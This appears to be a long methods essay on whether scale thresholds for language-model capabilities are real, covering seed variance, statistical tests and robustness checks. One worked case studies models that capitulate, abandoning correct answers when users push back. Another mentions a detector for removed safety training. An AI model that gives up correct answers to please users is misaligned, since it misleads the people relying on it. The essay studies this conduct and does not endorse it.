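When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at or above chance in every run. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size. But they trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so extra training may explain part of the difference. Their appendix also lists 20 seeds per mixture for the larger model, instead of 80.

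### Testing for two clusters

A histogram of 80 scores can show two humps by chance. The usual check is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, defined as the distance between the data and the closest distribution with a single peak:

$$\text{Dip} = \min_{G}\ \max_{x}\ |F(x) - G(x)|$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of runs that scored *x* or less, and *G* is the corresponding curve for any single-peaked distribution. If some runs score exactly 0% and the rest exactly 100%, the dip is half the share of the smaller group, which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.05 when one run in ten scores 100%.

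The p-value comes from comparing the observed dip with the dips of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution. With 80 runs, only 5% of those samples have a dip above roughly 0.056. The test can therefore detect a smaller cluster only if it contains at least about nine runs, and it will miss a skill that only two or three runs in 80 acquire.

For the 0.5-billion Qwen model trained with 10% MMLU questions, the dip test gave a p-value below 0.001. Zhao and colleagues applied the test to the loss on the answers, which is continuous, so the two clusters did not come from marking answers right or wrong. On addition, they used the highest loss on any token in the answer and again found clusters, but this is weaker evidence because a score that depends on the worst token behaves somewhat like exact match. The training loss of 80 runs formed a single smooth peak, so a developer watching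 only that loss would not have seen that the runs were splitting into two groups.

Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) point out in *Z-Dip* that, with enough data, the dip test rejects the hypothesis of a single peak because of trivial irregularities. Dips from samples of different sizes are also not comparable, so *Z-Dip* subtracts the average dip that chance would produce at that sample size and divides by the standard deviation of those chance dips. Studies of training runs seldom have enough runs for the first problem to arise.

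A standard deviation is a poor substitute for looking at each run's score, because it doesn't show whether the scores form one cluster or several. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) uses it to summarise ten training runs of one model, which works well if there is one cluster. But if five runs scored 0% and five scored 60%, the average would be 30%, even though no run scored near that.

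### The smallest size that can succeed

Zhao and colleagues call the smallest size at which a training run can succeed the minimum capacity. For addition, this was three layers in networks with eight heads, or two heads in networks with six layers. Every run below the minimum capacity failed, and a separate cluster of successful runs appeared once networks reached it. Most runs at that size still failed, so the most common result jumped only at a larger size.

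There are thus two thresholds, the smallest size at which any run learns the skill and the larger size at which a typical run does. A study with one run per size will usually find the larger one. If a tenth of runs succeed at the smallest size, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the skill, and a team would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The difference matters for dangerous abilities because someone who has the resources to train repeatedly might obtain one in a model below the larger threshold.

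Even the minimum capacity is an estimate, because the true success rate at a given size could be as high as 1.5% when all 200 runs fail. It also doesn't correspond to a single parameter count. The two minimum sizes for addition have about 9.4 million and 1.2 million parameters by the usual approximation for these networks (12 × layers × width², excluding the token tables). On the counting task, one-layer networks failed at every width tested, even though they were almost perfect on sequences of the length they were trained on.

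It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models. The addition and counting networks are tiny, and their tasks test a special kind of generalisation, to lengths not seen in training. The Qwen runs share nearly all of their pretrained parameters, so they leave out differences that would develop over a full pretraining. They could also exaggerate the split, because each model had only a small amount of data from which to relearn how to produce answers.

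### One run at each of four sizes

Suppose a skill has no threshold in this range. At four model sizes, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of training runs acquire it, and a team trains one model of each size. The probability that only the two larger models succeed is

$$0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 0.23$$

The other outcomes follow in the same way:

| Result of the four runs | Probability |
|---|---|
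| Only the largest succeeds | 15% |
| The two largest succeed | 23% |
| The three largest succeed | 15% |
| All succeed or all fail | 8% |
| A model succeeds and a larger one fails | 39% |

The first three rows each look like a clean step, but in a different place, and their probabilities add up to 54%. If two teams each ran this experiment and each found a clean step, they would put it in different places about 65% of the time.

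Extra runs help only if the team reports them properly. With three runs per size, a team might say that a size has the skill when at least two of the three succeed. That raises the chance of a clean step from 54% to 70%, because a majority of three runs is more likely than a single run to fail at the size with a 40% success rate and to succeed at the size with a 60% rate. With very many runs, the majority result would always change between the second and third sizes, while the share of successful runs would approach the straight line from 20% to 80%.

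### How much ordinary language models vary

The best public evidence on full pretraining is more reassuring. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds per size, for a total of ten runs per size including the originals. Average accuracy was largely consistent across runs of the same size. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had sudden loss spikes during training.

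However, both outliers were among the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters. Average scores were stable, but runs of the same size agreed on individual questions at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On four of the eight benchmarks, models of every size scored at chance, so the collection could not show whether runs split into clusters when those skills begin to develop.

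Larger models may vary less between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar across seeds again, while the smaller models' predictions never did.

Zhao and colleagues found a case in which larger networks varied more between training runs than smaller ones. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front (correct English), or move whichever auxiliary comes first. They then tested the networks on sentences where the rules give different answers, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, because they followed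 neither rule consistently. Networks with six layers consistently followed one rule or the other, so most scored 100% and some scored 0%.

### Why the same model learns a skill at different times

A mechanism for these differences comes from a June 2026 study, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined ten Pythia runs at each of the five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In their main test, a model reads a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. They date the arrival of the skill to the first saved copy of the model whose most probable next token is the right one:

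$$t^* = \min\{t : \arg\max_y\, p_t(y \mid x) = y^*\}$$

All ten runs learned the test string at 160 and 410 million parameters, while some runs of smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at widely different times, but larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low until shortly before the model learned the string, then rose sharply, so the jump was not caused by scoring only the model's top answer.

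An attention head's pattern is the set of weights it gives to earlier tokens. To find what had changed inside the network, the researchers next took the patterns from just after the model acquired the skill and inserted them, one head at a time, into the copy saved just before. Inserting the 16 most effective patterns together recovered most of the improvement. One of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. Before the jump, both had spread their attention almost evenly.

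Baherwani and colleagues could also remove the delay before learning in artificial tasks where the right attention pattern is known. One task required each output to depend on a few particular positions in a long input. With inputs of 512 cells, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps, but learning began almost at once when the researchers pushed attention towards the right positions. Adding attention heads also sped up learning. The researchers suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, which would explain why larger models tend to find it sooner.

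If the time at which a model learns an ability is random, a size threshold also depends on when training stops. A small model may fail because training ended before it learned the ability, and it might have succeeded with more text. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) gives an example from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and starts to generalise much later. Across ten set-ups with five seeds each, the time to generalise typically varied by 8% between seeds. It varied most, by 18%, in a set-up where chance could decide whether the network generalised before training ended at 150,000 steps.

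The Pythia results come from testing elementary skills, with one prompt each, in models below 1 billion parameters. The choice of prompt affects the result. In a follow-up with several strings to copy, only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter runs copied all of them, although all ten had copied the original string. Within a single run, the model also became able to copy different strings at different training steps.

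### Forecasting when a particular run will learn

If one pattern has to form before another, the first might help predict when the second will form. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. An earlier formula, from *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), predicts when induction develops from the batch size and the length of text a model processes at once, so it gives the same answer for every seed. That is often close enough, since repeats with three seeds varied by only about 2 to 16%.

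Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. All of them learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe forecast when each network would learn it from the step at which a first-layer head began to attend to the previous token. Networks that showed this sign earlier almost always learned induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training needed to learn induction. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

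Fifteen other networks could not learn induction, because their text had no repetition or they had only one layer, and none triggered the alarm. Howe then publicly committed to the rule before training new networks. The rule predicted the right 300-step window for all ten runs of a wider network and for nine of ten runs on a new artificial language.

The alarm failed when attention to the previous token was useful for another reason. In a language built that way, it went off in all ten networks that could not learn induction. Requiring an early improvement in copying as well removed the false alarms. The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed, since halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. A proportional rule held up better:

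$$t_{\text{skill}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

It covered all five runs in a final test at a new learning rate.

These forecasts predict when a run will learn a skill, but a comparison of sizes depends more on whether the run learns it at all. Howe's 30 ordinary runs all succeeded, and the slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. The method also needs a known precursor and a set of practice runs to calibrate it. Few dangerous abilities have a known precursor, and developers seldom have repeated runs of their largest models.

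### When retraining is too expensive

A team that can afford a few extra runs should spend them just below the cut point. The largest failing model is cheaper to retrain than the models above it, and a single success would disprove the claim that its size is too small. Repeated failure is informative too, though it takes many runs. After *n* failures and no successes, the highest success rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence is

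$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Failed runs | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

A single failed run therefore says very little about what its size can do.

Some teams repeat only part of an experiment. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used one seed per set-up for its main result and three for a subset, and its scaling exponent barely changed, from 1.72 to 1.70. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether practice on artificial languages helps a model before it sees real text. The average gain was 1.7 to 1.9 points across three seeds, but the effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a stable average doesn't guarantee that each skill in it is stable.

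The spread of scores near the end of one run can be measured without further training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared this spread with the spread between retrained models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between saved copies from one run also varied more between runs. Across benchmarks, the spread late in a run explained 82% of the variation in noise from initial parameters and 86% of the variation in noise from data order.

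Another substitute is to repeat only the last part of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the final tenth of training for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, using three separate sets of text. The average scores were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%.

Near a threshold, noise estimated from a run's last saved copies or from late restarts can be far lower than the variation between full runs. If the run has failed to learn a skill, those copies may all score close to zero, and three restarts from 90% of the way through training may all fail in the same way. The estimated noise would then be tiny, even if half of all full runs would have learned the skill.

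Fine-tuning often takes little enough compute to repeat in full. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one recipe with only the seed changed and tested each resulting model on the same 1,000 items. The variation between runs was about twice the 3.4-point sampling error expected for a test of that length. Such repeats can show whether a gap comes from luck in fine-tuning, but not whether it comes from luck in pretraining, because they all start from the same pretrained model.

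## Checking whether a threshold survives changes in the study

Retraining a model shows how much of a gap comes from chance in training. A gap can also come from the researchers' choices, such as which models they include, how they word the prompts and where they set the pass mark. A robustness check changes one of these choices and repeats the analysis to see whether the cut point moves. Each check tests a particular rival explanation, so a threshold can pass several checks and still result from something nobody varied.

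| Change | Rival explanation it tests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one model | One unusual model creates the gap | Whether the remaining models share a flaw |
| Drop one family | One developer's recipe supplies most of the successes or failures | Whether the threshold holds in untested families |
| Change the metric | The scoring rule turns a smooth trend into a jump | Whether models learned the skill suddenly |
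| Move the pass mark | The threshold exists only at one pass mark | Whether there is a step, since a steep smooth trend can also pass |
| Reword the prompts | Small models misread one wording | Whether they would succeed after extra training |
| Use fresh items | The original items were a lucky sample, or some models had seen them | Whether the result extends to other kinds of task |
| Add sizes near the cut | A smooth rise lies hidden between two tested sizes | What happens inside the gaps that remain |
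| Repeat in a second family | The threshold belongs to one recipe | Whether size is the cause, if other things changed with size in both families |
| Predict an untested model | The analysis fits only the scores already known | Whether there is a step, if a smooth trend predicts the same score |

Researchers should choose the main analysis and the checks before they see the scores. Trying several pass marks and reporting the one with the cleanest split exaggerates the evidence, as does searching for the best cut point. To guard against this, researchers can preregister the study by publishing a dated plan that fixes the hypotheses, the models and the pass marks. Readers can then compare the plan with the finished paper.

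Even a preregistered test provides no evidence if no model could fail it. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, preregistered pass marks for eight properties of language models that affect how easily people can adapt them. To pass one test, 32 measurements of the direction in which training would push a model had to vary in at most 32 independent ways. Thirty-two measurements can't vary in more ways than that, so every model would have passed. The researchers noticed this later and stopped counting the result as evidence.

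### A worked case: capitulation under pushback

In November 2026, Saad Aamir and Muhammad Awais Bin Adil published *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a study of whether a model's internal activity shows that it is about to capitulate, and whether this signal appears only in larger models. Capitulating here means giving up a correct answer because the user objects.

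The researchers tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion. Each model answered factual questions from a pool of 568. The user then expressed simple doubt, cited an authority, showed distress or said that other people disagreed, and the model replied again. The researchers counted a flip if a correct answer became wrong and a hold if it stayed correct. Another language model graded the replies, and its grades matched one author's on 81% of a sample of 200.

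The researchers recorded the activations (the numbers that pass between a model's layers) just before the second reply. For questions that had produced both flips and holds, they averaged the difference between the flip activations and the hold activations. The further an activation pattern lay along the resulting direction, the more it resembled a flip. They tested each question with a direction fitted only on the other questions.

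Their measure of success was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If *s* is a case's position along the direction, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{flip}} > s_{\text{hold}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{flip}} = s_{\text{hold}})$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher value than a randomly chosen hold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Before collecting any data, Aamir and Bin Adil set the pass mark at 0.70.

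They also used two safeguards. The first was a shuffled-label null, which measures how the method scores when there is no signal. They shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times, refitted the direction each time, and required the real AUROC to exceed the average shuffled AUROC by two standard deviations. The second was a positive control, in which the same method had to detect a signal known to exist: whether the conversation contained any pushback. It scored 1.000 in all eight models, which shows that the method can detect an easy signal. But pushback is much easier to detect than a coming flip, so the control doesn't show that the method could find a faint signal.

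| Model | Questions with both outcomes | Shuffled-label limit | AUROC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 17 | 0.686 | 0.678 | Fail |
| Qwen 1.5B | 61 | 0.580 | 0.632 | Fail |
| Qwen 3B | 66 | 0.572 | 0.617 | Fail |
| Qwen 7B | 75 | 0.574 | 0.778 | Pass |
| Qwen 14B | 61 | 0.618 | 0.720 | Pass |
| Llama 1B | 84 | 0.559 | 0.569 | Fail |
| Llama 3B | 84 | 0.603 | 0.655 | Fail |
| Llama 8B | 84 | 0.602 | 0.710 | Pass |

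No model below 7 billion parameters passed, and all three models at or above that size did. In both families, a usable signal, as the preregistered pass mark defines it, appears somewhere between 3 billion parameters and 7 or 8 billion. The results don't support a general step, because Qwen's AUROC jumps from 0.617 to 0.778 between 3 and 7 billion parameters but Llama's climbs gradually. Aamir and Bin Adil also distinguish the threshold from the step, and treat the step as specific to Qwen.

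Even the rise in performance across the Llama models is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the three models are closely related. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter one and training them to imitate larger Llama models.

The surviving claim also depends on the pass mark. With the shuffled-label requirement unchanged, other pass marks would have given these results:

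| Pass mark | Qwen models that pass | Llama models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B | 3B, 8B |
| 0.65 | 7B, 14B | 3B, 8B |
| 0.70 | 7B, 14B | 8B |
| 0.75 | 7B | None |

The two families agree only if the pass mark is between about 0.66 and 0.71. The researchers fixed 0.70 in advance, so they can't have picked it to make the families agree, but a slightly higher pass mark would still end the agreement.

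The paper gives no confidence intervals for the AUROCs. If every question supplied four cases, a standard approximation puts the standard errors at 0.03 to 0.035. Llama 8B's AUROC is then only a third of a standard error above the pass mark. Qwen's jump between 3 and 7 billion parameters is about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. The fall from 0.778 at 7 billion to 0.720 at 14 billion is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be chance, or the signal may have stopped growing. Aamir and Bin Adil note that the 14-billion model rarely capitulated, which left only 123 flips to learn from.

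### Removing the signal

A signal can predict a model's behavior without helping to cause it. To test for a causal role, Aamir and Bin Adil removed the activations' component along the direction at every layer and repeated the conversations on held-out questions.

| Model | Flip rate before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
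| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 8B | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Removal prevented about a quarter of the flips in Qwen 7B and had no detectable effect in Llama 8B. The interval for Llama rules out a reduction as large as Qwen 7B's. However, the software used for this test made Llama fall into repetitive loops in 13% of replies, with or without the removal.

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the further a direction clears the pass mark, the more likely it is to affect behaviour. Three models are too few to establish this. If removal worked in only one of them for unrelated reasons, that model would still have the highest AUROC a third of the time. The test on Qwen 1.5B was meant to show that removing a direction that fails the mark does nothing, but its interval includes an effect as large as Qwen 7B's. The researchers also planned a removal test on Qwen 14B but postponed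 it under a spending limit set in the same plan.

The signal may also partly reflect the kind of pushback. Qwen 7B flipped under simple doubt but not distress on 49 questions, and under distress but not simple doubt on 15. A direction that only detected simple doubt would therefore predict flips better than chance. The shuffled-label null can't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between flips and the kind of pushback. In an unplanned check, the researchers fitted a separate direction for each kind. The directions were all positively related, but the weakest similarity in Qwen 7B was only 0.10, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

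### Precision and wording

Computers can store a model's numbers in 32 bits each or, to save memory, in 16. Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model in 32 bits and in two 16-bit formats. The 16-bit versions gave the same label as the 32-bit version in only 88.4% and 89.6% of cases. Their plan required 95%, so they ran everything in 32 bits, which limited them to models of at most 14 billion parameters.

Changing 60 of 600 labels could move the flip rate by as much as ten points. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the rate typically moves by about 1.3 points, which is still large compared with an effect of 4.8 points. Numerical precision can also create a false threshold if a study runs its small models in 32-bit precision and its large ones in 16-bit to fit them into memory.

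The wording of the pushback also mattered. In an earlier study, the same researchers used one sentence for each kind of pushback and found that distress affected Llama 1B far more than simple doubt did. That difference disappeared when the new study used five wordings of each, so it had come from the particular sentences used. In the new study, Llama 1B flipped on 30 questions only under distress and on 35 only under simple doubt.

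Preregistration also revealed a failed prediction. The researchers had expected pushback to turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right at every model size. They measured this as the share of right answers that became wrong divided by the share of wrong answers that became right. This ratio fell steadily from 5.0 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.7 in the largest, and from 3.6 to 1.0 in Llama. Behaviour therefore changed smoothly over the same range of sizes in which Qwen's internal signal jumped.

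### Leaving models out

Some thresholds depend on a single result. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* estimates a threshold of about 50 billion active parameters, but the estimate relies on the borrowed score at 70 billion. Without it, the scores give little evidence that performance rises with size. When three agents built on the same model worked together, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters solved 80% of the reasoning tasks, Mixtral with 12 billion active parameters 53%, and Llama 2 with 13 billion 20%, in 15 trials each. The appendix gives a 95% interval of 42 to 58 billion for the threshold, but the logarithms printed beside it correspond to about 11 to 107 billion.

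In the load-balancer study, *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, the smallest model has an F1 score of zero. Leaving it out keeps the best-fitting step for F1 between 1.7 and 2 billion total parameters, so that model did not determine the cut point. It did account for most of the misfit, because the squared error falls from 0.37 to 0.07 without it. The range of plausible cut points also narrows, from between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters to between 1.7 and 4 billion.

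Leave-one-out results look more precise than they are, because the repeated analyses share nearly all their data. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fitted a scaling law to six Pythia models and refitted it six times, leaving out a different model each time. The exponent stayed between 0.079 and 0.102, with a standard deviation of 0.008. To turn that spread into a standard error, one has to scale it up:

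$$SE = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}} \times SD_{\text{leave-one-out}}$$

With six models, the factor is about 2, so the standard error is 0.016 and the exponent could plausibly be between 0.06 and 0.12. All six models come from one family, so leaving some out can't show whether the law depends on the training recipe.

A stricter version recalculates the threshold without one model, then uses it to classify that model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) does this for a tool that looks for signs that someone has removed a model's safety training. The original threshold was 3.5. When the researchers left out each of the 14 models in turn, the recalculated threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55, and only 10 of the 14 omitted models were classified correctly. One of the other four may have been mislabelled, since it was labelled safe but had complied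 with 95% of the requests in a behavioural test.

Researchers can also leave out one group of questions at a time to check whether a gap depends on any single group. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people compared answers from ten models with expert answers to 62 questions. The Claude and Gemini models deviated from the expert answers by 47% and 49%, and the other eight by 78% to 81%. Leaving out any one of the six subject areas puts Gemini's average between 41% and 54%, still far from the other eight. But on professional knowledge alone, Gemini deviated by 82.7%, in the middle of the weaker group. The check therefore shows that no single area creates the gap, but not that the gap exists in every area.

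### Moving the pass mark or changing the metric

Moving a cutoff can change which tier a model falls in while barely changing the models' ranking. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) counts a response as risky if it meets at least 30% of a list of criteria. When the researchers raised that cutoff from 10% to 50%, the models stayed in almost the same order, but the share of risky responses fell smoothly, from 87.4% to 49.7% for one Qwen model. If a model were classed as risky when more than half of its responses were risky, this one would have changed tier.

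Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko varied their pass marks after the fact but kept their original conclusions, because adopting a new mark at that stage would have defeated the purpose of fixing it in advance. One test checked whether the effects of two separate updates to a model add up. When they loosened the error limit from 0.10 to 0.15 and then 0.20, the number of passes among six development models rose from two to four and then five. Among three models held back for a final test, none passed at 0.10 and one passed at each of the looser limits. The two that kept failing had 7 billion parameters, while no development model had more than 1.3 billion, so loosening the limit could not make up for the lack of larger development models.

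The choice of cutoff can reverse a result. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the severity of language models' mistakes from 0 to 4 and calculated a slope for each model. A lower slope means that severe mistakes make up more of the total. The calculation used only mistakes above a cutoff, which an algorithm chose separately for each model. Among 14 dense models, the correlation between size and slope was −0.56, which suggests that larger models make relatively more severe mistakes. With a fixed cutoff of 1.5 for every model, the correlation was +0.84.

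Wang argues that both results are real and describe different parts of the distribution. The separate cutoffs may also have produced part of the negative correlation. Six of the 21 models in the full study received the highest cutoff, 3.0, and five of those had fewer than 10 billion parameters. A high cutoff leaves little room below the maximum of 4, which raises the slope. If mistakes were spread evenly over the remaining grades, the slope would be 0.58 with a cutoff of 3.0 and 0.43 with a cutoff of 2.5. Wang also found that many pairs of equally accurate models have different slopes. This result held after removing any one of eight subject areas, with 25 to 41 such pairs compared with the original 30, but that check provides no evidence about the correlation with size.

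The load-balancer threshold holds up better when the metric changes. All eight models above the published threshold reduced the errors that reached users by about 88%, and the models below it were unreliable on this measure too. But both measures come from the same decisions in the same runs, so a problem with the instructions would affect both.

The gap that Aledhari and colleagues found between Claude and ChatGPT depends much more on the metric. It was 33.5 points in the human ratings but only 1.2 points in an automated measure of similarity to the expert answers. They argue that automated measures miss real differences in quality, but acknowledge that a good answer could get a poor rating for differing from the single expert answer.

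### The same task in two projects

Two research groups that test the same skill usually differ in many small ways at once. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how much these differences matter. They studied how scores on 46 tasks from a 2024 project by Samir Gadre and colleagues changed as pretraining loss fell. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved along a simple, predictable curve. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend or rose in an S-shape.

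Ten of the tasks also appeared in a 2025 project by Ian Magnusson and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of both sets of models on the same text and highlighted three tasks on which the trends differed:

- On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in Gadre's project but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. Gadre's version had fewer answer choices, which raises the score from guessing.
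- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, there was a trend in Gadre's project but none in Magnusson's, whose models covered a narrower range of loss.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the shape of the rise and the amount of noise differed.

The projects also used different architectures, prompts and numbers of worked examples, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. Lourie and colleagues left SIQA, one of the ten shared tasks, out of their analysis because the software in Gadre's project had a wrong answer key for it.

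A threshold found in only one set-up may be a product of that set-up. A study may miss the threshold altogether if its models cover too narrow a range, and changing the number of answer choices can change the shape of the performance curve. To claim that a skill begins at a certain scale, researchers need to find a similar cut point in at least one other set-up. If two set-ups disagree, researchers have to change one thing at a time to learn why.

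The choice of scale measure can also change the conclusion. Researchers compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better than the C4 models at a given loss. The order reversed when they measured loss on program code. Anyone who states a threshold as a pretraining loss therefore needs to name the text used to measure it.

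Some irregular curves may come from poorly tuned small models. In a follow-up from October 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and other researchers trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters under many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They could accurately predict how loss fell with scale when they tried 256 combinations per size, but could not reliably see the trend with 4 or 16. About 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, a random search needs about 37 runs for a 95% chance of finding a good combination for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one. If a team tries ten combinations at every size, its small models will probably end up further from their best loss than its large ones, which exaggerates the gap between them.

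Other failures have little to do with the skill being tested. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) tested whether models can write out the parameters of a small neural network directly. Its five open models, from 494 million to 8 billion parameters, all ran on one laptop graphics card at the same 4-bit precision, so precision could not explain differences between sizes. But the 4-billion model ran out of space while still reasoning, and the card lacked the memory for the longer attempt the plan allowed, so the failure may reflect the card's limits as much as the model's.

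*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports a "capability floor" in forecasting, at about 115 on an index of general ability. Below it, many replies contained no forecast that the software could read. Two of three additional models failed the requirement that at least 80% of replies be readable on every question set they attempted. One of those two scored 116 on the index, slightly above the supposed floor. Using more lenient software, or a tool that forces replies into the right format, would help show whether these models lack forecasting skill or only the ability to follow the format.

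### Passing a check with few models or few errors

A threshold can pass a check because the check was too weak to find a problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measured whether one kind of error becomes more frequent late in long tasks. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the error rate rose about fourteenfold, from 0.0007 to 0.0096 per step. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed no clear rise, which could look like a threshold above which models stay reliable.

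The researchers call the results for the 14-billion and 32-billion models inconclusive. If the error rate had stayed constant, they would have expected only 2.8 late errors from the 14-billion model, so only seven or more would have shown a rise at the 5% level. The 32-billion model made just two errors in total. Both models clearly made fewer errors than the 8-billion model, but the experiment couldn't show whether their error rates also rose.

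Agreement between two families can be weak evidence too. In the capitulation study, the first Llama model to pass could have been the one with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, or none could have passed. If these four outcomes were equally likely, Llama would have matched Qwen's result by chance a quarter of the time. Testing more Llama sizes between 3 and 8 billion parameters would make a chance match less likely.

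To show that a change made no important difference, a non-significant result is not enough. Researchers can use an equivalence test, which starts by setting the largest difference Δ that they would consider unimportant. If *d* is the measured difference, they then check that

$$-\Delta < d - 1.645\,SE \quad\text{and}\quad d + 1.645\,SE < \Delta$$

Aledhari and colleagues tested their eight weaker models for equivalence. All 28 pairs were equivalent within 5 points, and 24 within 3. These results are much better evidence that the models performed alike than the lack of a significant difference between them is.

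Such tests need a lot of data. Suppose a study rewords its prompts and the new wording has no effect on a model with 50% accuracy. If the two sets of results correlate at 0.5 across items, the study needs about 860 items for an 80% chance of showing that the change is smaller than 5 points. With 50 items it could not show this, because the standard error would be about 7 points.
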